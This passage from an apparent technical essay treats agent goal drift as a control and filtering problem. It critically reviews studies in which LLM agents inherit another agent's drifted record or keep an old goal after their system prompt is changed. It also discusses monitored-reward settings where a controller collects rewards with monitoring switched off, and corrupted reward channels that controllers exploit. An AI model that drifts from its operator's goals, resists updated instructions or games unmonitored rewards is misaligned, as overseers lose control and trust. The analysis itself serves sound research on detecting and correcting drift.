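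The opposite mistake, assuming a random walk when the target reverts, is harder to notice because one-step forecasts are nearly right. At 100 steps, the controller predicts a standard deviation of 7.1, but the real figure is 1.6. If the target jumps, a model that expects small changes at every step makes errors smaller than it predicts most of the time, then one of more than five standard deviations. Change-detection methods test for this pattern. When no drift model fits well, a controller can rely on a variation budget, which only caps the total change.

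### Do conversations drift without limit?

Language-model agents provide some data for tests of this kind. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's behaviour keeps moving further from its instructions as a conversation gets longer. At each turn, they compared the model with GPT-4.1, which was given the original goal and the same conversation. Their measure D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next piece of text, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

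In one task, a model had to rewrite a passage repeatedly over eight turns. Each version had to have exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone and a limited length, while the user asked for changes such as a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. In the other, based on the benchmark τ-bench, language models played customers with fixed goals who talked to a shop or an airline. Some runs included reminders of the goal, at turns 3 and 6 in the first task and turns 4 and 7 in the second.

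D fluctuated but did not keep growing. In the customer task, reminders reduced its average by 6% to 12%, depending on the model. Reminders also raised the customers' average scores for alignment with their goals, as judged by another language model, from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 on a five-point scale.

Dongre and colleagues then fitted the line ΔD = a + bD to the turn-to-turn changes in D. They interpreted a negative b as a restoring force and −a/b as the level to which D returns.

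| Model | Condition | b | Fitted level −a/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no reminders | −0.96 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | reminders | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | no reminders | −1.05 | 14.8 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | reminders | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | no reminders | −1.43 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | reminders | −2.44 | 17.6 |

The slopes are all negative, but three are close to −1, which is also what pure noise would give. If D at each turn is a fixed level plus independent noise, the expected change is the level minus the present value, and the line would explain half of the variance in the changes. For GPT-4.1 and the larger LLaMA model without reminders, it explains 49%. These two fits are therefore what we would expect if D at each turn were independent of its previous value, and they provide no evidence of a slow drift that something pulls back.

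The fits also seem to rest on only seven points each. Eight turns contain seven changes, and all six rank correlations that Dongre and colleagues report between D and its change are multiples of 1/28, as they would be with seven pairs of values. With so few points, a random walk would often give a clearly negative slope too.

A restoring force can also be too strong for D to settle. Under the fitted line, the distance from the fitted level is multiplied by 1 + b at each turn, so D settles only if b lies between −2 and 0. The value of −2.44 gives a factor of −1.44, so D would overshoot the fitted level by more each turn. The small sample or the reminders, which disturb the series partway through, probably explain this value, but it shows that a negative b alone does not establish stability. Dongre and colleagues also describe a consistent downward shift under reminders, although the fitted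 level of the larger LLaMA model rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

The sign of the coefficient is worth checking in other work too. In *Governance- and Security-by-Design*, Joshi and Shukla model competing objectives in AI agents with a stochastic differential equation and report fits that explain 50% to 74% of the variance. For the strategy they describe as converging stably, they give each objective a drift of +0.08x, which would push x away from zero and double it about every nine units of time.

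The experiments by Dongre and colleagues are good evidence against rapid, unlimited growth within about ten turns. They can't distinguish mean reversion from a slow random walk over hundreds of turns, because a walk with small steps would hardly spread in ten.

### When an agent inherits another agent's record

Other experiments give an agent a reason to change course. They start from a goal-drift evaluation by Arike and colleagues (2025), in which a language model manages a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) tells the model either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. No stock serves both goals, and messages and news items push the model towards the goal it was not given.

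Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated this with newer models. They scored drift as

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

When the agent has invested everything, this is the share in the wrong stocks. Each setting used ten random seeds. Over 30 steps of pressure towards lower emissions, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its profit goal, while all the newer models showed zero or very little drift.

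The result changed when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. They received its 30 steps as their own history and continued for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally increased it. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

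In another setting, the system prompt told the agent to minimise emissions for a first phase and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase and ten more steps, and then the newer models took over. When the first phase lasted 16 steps, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently reached a score of zero within ten steps. When it lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did.

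Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents follow a change in the standard. They had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its system prompt to require low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched at once, but the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept to the old goal. Almost every run followed one goal or the other completely.

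A jump model fits this all-or-nothing behaviour better than a Gaussian one. However, the takeover results show that the current mode and a fixed table of probabilities would not be enough. The same model with the same system prompt behaves differently depending on the content and length of the record it inherits. To preserve the Markov property, a modeller would have to include the conversation, or a summary of it, in the state.

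The experiments also leave the rates of drift quite uncertain. Ten runs of 30 steps give 300 steps per model. If an agent has a constant probability of slipping at each step, seeing no slips in 300 steps rules out probabilities above about 1%, with 95% confidence. A probability of 1% would still mean a 63% chance of at least one slip within 100 steps. The rates could differ between contexts. Menon and colleagues ran similar tests in a simulated emergency room and found that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the environment.

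### A changed goal or changed behaviour?

In a control model, the agent's goal is θ, while its actions and their results are part of x. Both groups of experimenters measure x, so they can only infer what happened to θ.

The divergence that Dongre and colleagues measure includes everything that makes one model write differently from another. LLaMA 3.1 70B has a fitted level of about 15 in the rewriting task, and much of that could be a difference in wording present from the first turn. They treat D as a proxy. They also distinguish between losing relevant information from the conversation and departing from intended values, and they study only the first.

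The portfolio score can also change when the goal hasn't, or stay high after the goal is corrected. In the 32-step setting, most of the newer models put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Suppose an agent adopts the right goal at once but sells only a quarter of its remaining wrong stocks at each step. Its score falls from 1 to 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42. A fitted line would show slow mean reversion with a slope of −0.25, even though the goal changed in a single step. By the formula above, an agent that left its whole budget uninvested would score 0.5, whatever its goal.

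Menon and colleagues count the failure to sell as goal drift because the system prompt explicitly required the agent to use the whole budget and the models had done so in other settings. That is reasonable if drift means any departure from instructions. But choosing a correction requires distinguishing a changed goal from a failure to carry out the right one, since a reminder of the goal may not help an agent that is already pursuing it but doing so poorly.

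Errors caused by ambiguous instructions can also look like drift. When Menon and colleagues did not state that the budget included stocks already held, GPT-5-mini no longer followed the goal perfectly. In a separate test without outside pressure, they put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in the user's first message. Both GPT models followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it drifted in several other settings. The Gemini models and the standard Claude model mostly followed the user. An agent's choice between conflicting instructions is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will drift.

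We would get better evidence about θ from situations where each possible goal calls for a different new decision and old holdings don't matter. Scoring new investments separately from inherited ones would be a simple step toward this. It still wouldn't distinguish an agent that has changed its goal from one that has misread what the operator wants, because both would buy the wrong stocks.

### A guarantee that assumes mean reversion

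Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, proposes software that checks each of an agent's actions against a written contract and triggers a recovery procedure after some violations. The drift score D combines the weighted share of broken rules with a measure of how far the agent's recent mix of actions has moved from a reference. It lies between 0 and 1. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, restate the framework and its law of drift:

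dD = (α − γD)dt + σdW

Here α is the rate at which the agent drifts by itself, γ is the strength of the recovery (not a discount factor), and σ is the size of the noise. This is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process with κ = γ and μ = α/γ.

The mean m changes at the rate α − γm, and the variance V changes at the rate σ² − 2γV. Setting both rates to zero gives the long-run values m = α/γ and V = σ²/(2γ). By the theorem, the process converges exponentially fast to a Gaussian distribution with this mean and variance. The theorem also gives an upper bound of exp(−γη²/σ²) on the long-run probability that D exceeds its mean by more than η at a given moment.

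For example, if α = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, the mean is 0.2 and the variance is 0.04, so the standard deviation is also 0.2. Zero is then one standard deviation below the mean, and about 16% of the distribution lies below zero, even though a drift score cannot be negative.

Bhardwaj and colleagues treat the restriction to D ≥ 0 as a harmless simplification for well-designed contracts, where σ²γ is much smaller than 2α² and the part of the Gaussian below zero is negligible. In the example, σ²γ and 2α² both equal 0.02, so that part is not negligible. If D cannot fall below zero, its long-run distribution is the part of the Gaussian above zero, rescaled to a total probability of 1. Its mean is about 0.26 instead of 0.2, so the theorem would understate the average drift.

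Stronger enforcement makes this error worse, because the mean falls as 1/γ but the standard deviation only as 1/√γ. With γ = 2, the mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation 0.1, which puts 31% of the distribution below zero. With a floor at zero, the true mean would be about 0.10, twice the value in the theorem.

The recommended design criterion is γ > α, which keeps the expected drift below 1. This guarantee is weak, because D cannot exceed 1 by definition. A more useful criterion would require α/γ to stay below a set tolerance. For example, if the tolerance is 0.1 and α = 0.1, γ must be above 1, before any correction for the floor at zero.

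The theorem is correct for a process that obeys the equation, but the equation assumes most of the conclusion. In the equation, recovery strengthens in exact proportion to the drift, however large the drift gets, and α, γ and σ stay constant. If recovery had an upper limit below α and the rest of the model were unchanged, the expected drift would keep rising. Recovery that starts only after a violation might also produce sudden, jump-like drops in D.

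Little data supports the assumption. Bhardwaj reports that drift stayed below 0.27 across 1,980 sessions with seven models. A jump process could give the same result, as could a slow random walk if the sessions ended early enough. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite this figure again without repeating the measurement, and describe the drift dynamics as "carried, not tested". None of their experiments estimates α, γ or σ. They find almost no correlation between failures in successive missions (at most 0.055 in absolute value), but the missions are separate tasks, so this reveals little about drift within one long session.

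Even precise measurements of the long-run mean and variance of D would not determine the three parameters. For example, doubling both α and γ and raising σ to 0.28 leaves the mean and standard deviation at 0.2. Deviations fade faster after the change, because the correlation between values of D one unit of time apart is e^(−γ), which falls from 0.61 at γ = 0.5 to 0.37 at γ = 1. To estimate all three parameters, an experimenter would therefore need to track D over time within each session. Running the same agent with weaker and stronger enforcement would test the equation more directly, because doubling γ alone should halve both the mean and the variance wherever the floor at zero has little effect.

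## Estimating the hidden state and the current objective

A correct model of the drift does little to help a controller whose observations don't depend on θ. Suppose the tracking agent's controller knows where the target θ started, but afterwards measures only the agent's position x and not the gap between x and θ. The variance of θ, given everything the controller knows, grows by 0.5 per step and reaches 50 after 100 steps. The expected squared gap is at least this variance wherever the controller moves the agent, so no policy keeps the cost per step bounded.

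### What the observations can reveal

A hidden variable is *observable* if the observations carry enough information to recover it. For linear systems, there is a simple test. Collect the n hidden variables in a vector z and leave out the noise and the controller's pushes, whose effects it can subtract because it knows them:

z(t+1) = Az(t), y(t) = Cz(t)

Successive observations y equal Cz(0), CAz(0), CA²z(0) and so on. The controller can solve these equations for z(0) if and only if the matrix made by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n, meaning n linearly independent rows. Higher powers of A never add an independent row.

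In the tracking example, z = (x, θ) and A is the identity matrix, because neither variable affects the other. If the controller measures only x, then C and CA are both (1, 0), so the rank is 1 and the test fails. The test also fails in the original version, where the controller measures the gap and both rows are (1, −1), because the measurements would stay the same if x and θ both rose by 10. This second failure does no harm, because a controller only needs to recover the variables that affect its cost. Here the cost depends only on the gap, which passes the test when treated as the state by itself.

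The result is different when θ is the agent's own target and the agent closes half the distance to it at every step. The controller again measures only x, but now CA = (0.5, 0.5), which is independent of C, so the rank is 2. The agent's movements reveal its target:

x(t+1) − 0.5x(t) − u(t) = 0.5θ(t) + w(t)

The controller knows every term on the left-hand side, so each step gives it a noisy reading of θ. If its measurements of x are exact, the variance of the current θ settles at about 1.3 instead of growing without limit. An agent's behaviour therefore provides evidence of its goal, at least in situations where different goals lead to different behaviour, whereas a standard in people's minds may provide no evidence until they express it.

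A controller can still manage a hidden variable that fails the test if some action sets the variable to a known value. If the monitor of the two-mode agent raised alarms equally often in both modes, the alarms would not reveal the mode, but the controller could still limit the damage by resetting the agent on a schedule. The tracking controller, by contrast, has no action that returns the target to a known place.

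### Rewards that leave no trace

Control is harder when the controller has to learn what its actions do. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions, A and B, and two hypotheses. Under one hypothesis, A always leads to a state with reward 1 and B to a state with reward 0. Under the other, the rewards are reversed. The starting state has a reward of ½, and every state produces the same observation, so no amount of experience favours either hypothesis.

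If the hypotheses are equally likely, every policy has an expected reward of ½ per step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 5, while a controller given the correct hypothesis would get 9.5. This regret of 4.5 remains even though nothing in the example is irreversible and the controller can try both actions any number of times.

Replacing the unseen reward with its average under the belief, as in planning with a known model, does not remove the difficulty, because it changes regret even though it leaves the expected total reward of every policy unchanged. In the example, the substitute reward is always ½, even for the comparison controller that is given the right hypothesis, so the measured regret falls to zero although the controller has learned nothing.

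Kosoy solves this by restricting which rewards are allowed. An *instrumental state* consists of the probabilities of all future observations under every possible course of action. Two states with the same probabilities count as one, so they must have the same reward, which rules out the example above. The reward function must also be continuous and affine. Affine means that the reward of a mixture of two instrumental states is the corresponding mixture of their rewards. This is required because no experiment could distinguish the mixture from a lottery between the two states.

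Kosoy proves that every reward function of this kind has an experiment that is certain to end and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began. Running the experiment can lower the reward. In one illustration, a machine makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers. Opening a shutter shows the shape of the metal but also sends the tools into chaotic motion, which ruins the shape. The machine should therefore open the shutter only occasionally to check its work.

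With further conditions, Kosoy obtains a regret bound:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the controller sees the state, but only as a label whose meaning it may not know. A robot that sorts balls by weight, for example, may see which are gold and which are silver without knowing which metal is heavier.
- The controller knows an experiment for estimating the reward, and the expected length of the experiment is at most some finite number t_est.
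- There are no traps. A bad starting state can reduce the total reward only by a limited amount, τ, however long the run.

As γ approaches 1, the regret per step is then at most a constant times the cube root of

(τ + t_est)(D₁ + 1)(D₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))

where D₁ and D₂ measure the complexity of the set of possible reward functions. According to *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, the algorithm behind the bound draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, runs the reward experiment, and then draws again.

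The bound for hidden rewards has a cube root, whereas the corresponding bound for visible rewards has a square root. With all other factors fixed, lengthening the effective run from 1,000 to 1,000,000 steps reduces the cube root by a factor of about 8 and the square root by a factor of about 22. The bound also assumes that the unknown dynamics never change. If the standard drifts, the controller has to repeat its experiments because old results go out of date. In the tracking example, even if the controller read θ exactly every ten steps, the variance of θ would rise to 5 before the next reading.

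### Rewards that are only sometimes visible

Many controllers see their rewards only some of the time, for instance while a human supervisor is present. Parisi and colleagues proposed the *monitored Markov decision process* in 2024 for such cases. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as two linked MDPs, one for the environment and one for the monitor. The controller sees the states of both and chooses an action for each. The environment generates a reward at every step, and the monitor either passes it on or hides it.

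Rewards that the controller can't observe still count towards its total. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), by Parisi and colleagues, a button turns monitoring on and off, and the controller incurs a penalty while monitoring is on. The best policy is to walk to the rewarding cell with monitoring off and collect the reward without observing it. But a controller that hasn't yet identified the rewarding cell has to turn monitoring on and accept the penalty to find it. In the sparse-reward problem, by contrast, most rewards are zero, but the controller observes every one and learns something from each zero.

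Many learning algorithms explore by optimism, treating a poorly known action as good until experience corrects the estimate. *Beyond Optimism* points out that this can fail when rewards are hidden, because trying the action may not reduce the uncertainty. The paper's alternative strategy converges to an optimal policy, but the proof requires that the controller can repeatedly observe every reward under some conditions.

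Kazemipour and colleagues call a problem *unsolvable* if the controller can never observe some of the rewards. The controller then can't distinguish the true problem from others with the same dynamics but different values for the unseen rewards. They propose that it should choose the best policy for the worst of these problems. In their illustration, going up leads to gold and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure worth more than the gold, but the controller can never see which. The worst-case policy goes up, even if the treasure is there.

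Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm must combine optimism with pessimism. It adds a bonus proportional to 1/√N to each estimated reward, where N is the number of times the controller has seen that reward, and assumes the minimum for any reward it has never seen. Pessimism alone would make the controller stop looking too early for rewards that are merely hard to observe, so a separate exploration process makes it look for them first. Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first bound for this setting on how much experience a controller needs, and their algorithm learned faster than the earlier method in more than 48 benchmarks.

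The method needs a count for every combination of state and action. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) argues that many real applications have far too many states for that. Drift is also a problem because the 1/√N bonus relies on the average reward staying fixed. A hundred observations from before a change in θ would shrink the bonus even though the average reward they estimate no longer applies.

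Kazemipour and colleagues also assume a *truthful* monitor, which may hide a reward but never misreports one. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) instead studies the case where sensor errors or software bugs can make a low reward look high. A controller that maximises the reward it sees may then seek out these errors. The paper finds that standard learning methods do badly even under strong simplifying assumptions, and investigates giving the controller richer data as one remedy.

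### From prediction to Bayes' rule

When the observations do carry information, the filter extracts it in two stages. Prediction moves the old belief forward through the model. To end up in state s′, the system must have been in some state s and moved from there, so the Markov property gives

b⁻(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The minus sign marks a belief that does not yet include the new observation. Bayes' rule then multiplies the probability of each state by how likely the observation o is in that state, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

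b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) b⁻(s′) / P(o), with P(o) = Σₛ′ O(s′, a, o) b⁻(s′)

Here P(o) is the probability the filter assigned to the observation before it arrived. If the objective is also hidden, the same formulas apply to pairs (x, θ).

For the two-mode agent, one number is enough, the probability that the agent is off-goal. Suppose that the controller is certain that the agent is on-goal and then lets it run. Prediction raises the off-goal probability from 0 to 0.02. With the monitor's alarm rates of 0.6 off-goal and 0.1 on-goal, an alarm then raises it to

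0.6 × 0.02 / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.109

The table below repeats the calculation for further alarms. The last column shows the result if there had been no alarm at that step but an alarm at every earlier one.

| Step | After prediction | After an alarm | After silence instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.109 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.466 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 0.477 | 0.845 | 0.288 |

A single alarm is weak evidence that the agent is off-goal, because slips are rarer than false alarms. Each alarm multiplies the odds of being off-goal (the probability of being off-goal divided by the probability of being on-goal) by 6, and each silent step multiplies them by 4/9, so it takes a little over two silent steps to cancel an alarm. The probability of being off-goal never reaches zero while the agent runs, because the agent could have slipped on the latest step. After a long silence, the probability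 settles at 1.6%. A reset returns it to 0 immediately.

### The Kalman filter

When the state is a real number, we cannot sum over all states. But in a linear system with Gaussian noise, the belief is always Gaussian, so a mean m and a variance P describe it completely. The system is z(t+1) = Az(t) + Bu(t) + noise with covariance W, and the measurement is y(t) = Cz(t) + noise with covariance N. The *Kalman filter* applies the same two stages as before.

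Prediction:

m⁻ = Am + Bu, P⁻ = APAᵀ + W

Correction:

K = P⁻Cᵀ(CP⁻Cᵀ + N)⁻¹, m = m⁻ + K(y − Cm⁻), P = (I − KC)P⁻

The difference y − Cm⁻ is the forecast error, and the *gain* K determines how far the estimate moves in response to it. A large N lowers the gain, and a large P⁻ raises it, because the controller should rely more on the new measurement when its forecast is uncertain.

For the gap in the tracking example, A, B, C, W and N all equal 1. If the controller knows the initial gap, P starts at 0. Prediction raises the variance to 1, the gain is 0.5, and the measurement reduces the variance to 0.5. After the next two measurements, the variance is 0.6 and then 0.615. It approaches 0.618, the positive solution of P² + P − 1 = 0, and so does the gain. A controller that used only the latest measurement would have a variance of 1, so the filter's variance is eventually 38% lower.

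The equations for P and K contain neither the measurements nor the controller's pushes. An engineer can therefore calculate them in advance, and the choice of push does not affect how precise the estimate is. This is not true of the two-mode agent, whose belief can become more or less certain depending on which alarms arrive.

If the target moves in jumps, the belief is no longer Gaussian and the Kalman filter responds too slowly. After a jump of 4, each measurement reduces the average error to 38% of its previous value, which leaves an error of 1.5 after the first measurement, 0.6 after the second and 0.2 after the third.

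### Particle filters

A *particle filter* can handle most models, including those with jumps or nonlinear motion, because it only needs to simulate the system. It represents the belief as many guesses about the state, called particles. At each step, it moves each particle at random according to the model, weights it by the probability of the actual observation given that particle's state, and draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights.

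If the two-mode agent is tracked with 1,000 particles, all on-goal at first, about 20 slip off-goal in the first step. If an alarm follows, each of these 20 gets a weight of 0.6 and each of the other 980 gets 0.1. The off-goal share of the total weight is then 12/110, or 0.109, which matches the exact calculation. The number of particles that slip varies by chance, so the estimate has a typical error of about 0.02.

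With too few particles, the filter can miss a possibility. With 50 particles, there is a 36% chance that none of them moves off-goal in the first step, and the filter then estimates the off-goal probability as exactly zero, whatever the monitor does. The number of particles needed tends to grow very quickly with the number of hidden variables.

An objective that never changes is hard to estimate with particles, because each new draw discards some of their values of θ and nothing replaces them. After many steps, all the particles may share a single wrong value. If the model lets θ drift, the random movement keeps producing new values. For this reason, engineers sometimes add a little artificial drift to a constant θ, although this makes the estimate less precise.

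### Wrong starting beliefs and wrong models

A controller rarely knows the true initial probabilities. A filter is *stable* if the effect of the initial belief fades, so that two controllers that start with different beliefs but receive the same observations and take the same actions end up with nearly the same belief.

The Kalman filter for the gap is stable. Once the gain has settled, an error in the starting mean shrinks by a factor of 0.38 at each step, so an initial error of 10 falls to about 0.08 in five steps. The filter for the two-mode agent is stable too. Suppose one controller starts with a probability of 0% that the agent is off-goal and another starts with 50%. After five silent steps, these probabilities are 1.6% and 3.4%, and after ten they differ by less than 0.1 percentage points.

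A starting belief can fade because the observations are informative enough to overrule it, or because the system moves so randomly that where it started no longer matters. When the two-mode agent is left alone, the starting belief fades mostly because of the alarms, since slips alone would reduce the difference between the two beliefs by only 2% per step. The window bound of Lee, He and Hu is based on this slow rate. If θ is constant and does not affect the observations, the starting belief about it never fades.

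A stable filter can still fail if its model is wrong. If a filter gives slips zero probability and starts out certain that the agent has not slipped, its estimated probability of a slip stays at zero however many alarms it receives. Less extreme errors can make a filter overconfident. Suppose the tracking agent's controller assumes a disturbance variance of 0.01 for the gap when the true value is 1. Its gain settles at 0.095, so new measurements barely change the estimate. The calculated error variance is also 0.095, but the true mean squared error is 4.6, which is almost 50 times as large and much higher than the error from using the latest measurement alone.

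The controller can't measure this error directly because it never observes the true gap, but it does observe its forecast errors. The overconfident filter predicts a variance of 1.1 for them, but their actual variance is 6.6. Successive forecast errors also have a correlation of 0.75, whereas a correct filter's would be uncorrelated. Over 20 steps, a correct filter's average squared error divided by its predicted variance should be 1, give or take about 0.3, so a ratio near 6 would be easy to detect. An underconfident filter produces a ratio below 1 and successive errors that tend to alternate in sign.

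Similar checks work for discrete observations. Starting from certainty about the mode, the filter for the two-mode agent predicts a 16% chance of a second alarm after the first, and a 34% chance of a third after the second. If records of many runs show second and third alarms following much more often than this, the monitor may be repeating its mistakes. In the extreme case where an alarm always triggers two more, the extra alarms carry no information, and the off-goal probability after all three is 14%. A filter that treats them as independent evidence would calculate 85%.

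These tests can detect only errors that affect the predicted observations. If θ has no effect on the observations, a filter can forecast them perfectly and still be completely wrong about θ.

### What good performance forces an agent to remember

An explicit filter is sufficient for good decisions, but a controller might do equally well without one. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) asks what information an agent must retain to make good decisions, whatever its design.

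Nayebi turns prediction into bets. A test consists of a sequence of actions and an event that may occur in the observations that follow. The decision-maker bets on whether the event will occur, the actions are then carried out, and it succeeds if the bet was right. If the event has probability p, the margin m is the distance between p and ½. A decision-maker that makes the worse bet with probability w loses a fraction of the best achievable success rate equal to

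δ = w · 4m/(1 + 2m)

Choosing the worse bet therefore adds little regret when the two bets are nearly even and a lot when one is clearly better, so low average regret limits how often a decision-maker can get the clear-cut choices wrong. For example, if half of the tests have margins of at least 0.25 and the average regret is 5%, the probability of choosing the worse bet on those tests is at most 15%.

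The two-mode agent shows why this requires memory. Suppose the bet is on whether the monitor will raise at least four alarms in the next ten steps if the agent runs without resets. The probability is 82% after three alarms in a row from a certain start, but 26% after a long silence and one alarm. The latest observation is an alarm in both cases, so a controller that remembers nothing else has to make the same bet. It does best by always betting on at least four alarms, which loses nothing in the first case but 64% of the achievable success in the second, or 32% on average if the two are equally common. Nayebi proves a general lower bound on such losses for any memory that merges histories whose best bets are clear-cut and opposite, and in this example the bound is also 32%.

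A corollary applies to drifting objectives. If tests come from several hidden regimes, and the best bet on the same test differs clearly between them, a decision-maker with low regret must retain something that distinguishes the regimes. In a more popular account, *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (2026), Nayebi gives the example of an animal that must stay wary after a predator goes out of sight, and compares such lasting internal variables to basic functions of emotion.

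Good bets don't fully reveal beliefs, because a decision-maker bets the same way at a probability of 0.6 as at 0.9. Nayebi shows that even perfect play on such bets can leave the underlying probabilities undetermined. An experimenter can estimate them by offering choices between a bet on the event and lotteries with different known chances of winning. If the K lotteries have evenly spaced chances and the average regret is δ̄, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and an average regret of 1%, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15.

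The conclusion is less surprising because the tasks are predictions, and predicting well requires the information that the predictions depend on. Nayebi accepts that the results depend on the tests, and notes that a thermostat can control temperature well by reacting only to the present reading. The theorems also allow any form of memory. An agent that keeps its entire record retains every distinction, so for that agent the theorems add only that its decisions must use the relevant ones.

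*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves a stronger result for agents that come within a fraction δ < ½ of the best possible success rate on every goal up to a certain length. An experimenter can recover the transition probabilities between the hidden states by querying such an agent. In each query, the agent commits at the start to a given transition occurring either at most k times in n attempts or more than k times, and it succeeds if that happens. The experimenter estimates the probability from the value of k at which the agent switches its choice. With n = 100, δ = 0.2 and a true probability of ½, the error is at most about 0.09.

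Nayebi, by contrast, holds that low regret under partial observability does not reveal the hidden dynamics without further structure. Both can be right because Nayebi's bets are about observations, while Cifuentes's goals are about the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes points out that the latter result holds even if every state looks the same, but that it fails in that case if the goals are about observations. It might also fail if speed mattered, since the best policy in the proof makes one informed choice and then moves at random.

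In Kosoy's example, every state looks the same, so no agent could learn the transition probabilities from experience. An agent that met the theorem's condition would have to get them from somewhere else, such as its designer. The theorem recovers the model that a filter would use to track the present state, but it does not require the agent to run a filter.

### How language-model agents track a changing state

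A language-model agent often has the whole record of its past in its context, the text it can read when it answers. In principle it loses no information, but it can still fail to use the record properly. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls one such failure *state drift*, in which the agent acts on an outdated or incomplete version of a relevant fact that is in its context.

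One test for state drift used a version of LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, that puts all the necessary evidence into the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions, and judges from two model families both classified 16 of the failures as state drift. That is 44% of the failures (95% interval 30% to 60%), but only 5% of all the questions. Drift accounted for 10 of the 14 failures on questions that combine several sessions, and for 2 of the 8 on questions about a single updated fact. This comparison is uncertain because the numbers are small, but it suggests that following the consequences of a change is harder than noticing the change.

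The labels are uncertain too. A judge model from another family agreed only moderately with the original labels, and human annotators found less drift than the models did, so Fan and colleagues treat their rates as upper limits. The share of failures attributed to drift also varies by task. In another benchmark, it was 63.5% in shopping tasks but 19% in travel planning, where misunderstanding the request was more common.

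StateMemBench is designed to identify the cause of a failure without relying on judges. It contains 234 invented conversations spread over many sessions. A program generates each history as a list of events, such as a new rule, a changed value or a temporary exception, and computes the right answer by replaying them. For example, a project may plan for 1,600 annotators and use that total to calculate how many to hire from outside. If the total later falls to 1,200, the number of outside hires has to change too, even if nobody mentions it again. Some conversations test the opposite error, in which an agent discards an old answer that is still right.

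Models that received the whole conversation answered 15% of the questions correctly. Fan and colleagues' own method, StateMem, reached 36% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 21% for the best alternative on the same model. With the smaller Qwen-3.5-9B, StateMem reached 23%. StateMem stores facts separately and records the links between them. When a fact changes, StateMem marks the old version as replaced and flags everything that depended on it for recalculation. This resembles the prediction stage of a filter, which carries a change to the rest of the state, but StateMem keeps a single current value for each fact and doesn't use probabilities.

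The low scores show that a complete record is a poor substitute for an up-to-date summary. They don't measure how often agents err in ordinary use, because the benchmark selects conversations in which simple shortcuts give the wrong answer. Some apparent goal drift may have the same cause as these errors. After Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt, two models kept to the old goal even though the new instruction was in their context, as in Fan and colleagues' definition.

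In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied single steps in which an agent's reasoning ignored what it had just observed. They collected 100 such cases from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In one, the agent saw a knife on the table and went on searching for a knife. At three points in each step, they asked the model a yes-or-no question about the relevant fact and compared the scores it gave to the two answers. Before the action, the scores favoured neither answer. After the model had chosen the action but before it saw the result, the scores strongly favoured a wrong answer. The observation changed the scores only slightly, and they still favoured the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues call this *belief inertia*.

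The pattern resembles the overconfident Kalman filter, whose low gain keeps its estimate close to its forecast. Wang and colleagues chose these cases because the agent had ignored the observation, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is. When they added a description of the true state to the record, the models' answers became correct and the agents succeeded much more often. This is evidence that the wrong belief caused the failures, although the added text also repeated the ignored information more prominently.

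They then had agents write down what they expected to see, compare it with what they saw, and update a written belief before acting. This raised DeepSeek V3.2's success rate on familiar ALFWorld tasks only from 55.7% to 56.4% with a standard prompting method that already asks for reasoning. The gains were often larger for small models trained with the procedure. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, for example, improved from 70.8% to 79.1% on unfamiliar tasks after reinforcement learning.

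## Choosing actions in linear systems

The controller has to turn the filter's estimate into an action. The theory of how to do this is most complete for *LQG control*, where the system is linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. Multiplying the Kalman filter's estimate by a fixed matrix then gives the lowest expected cost of any admissible policy, linear or nonlinear. An engineer can calculate both this matrix and the filter's gains before the run starts.

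### Deriving the best push

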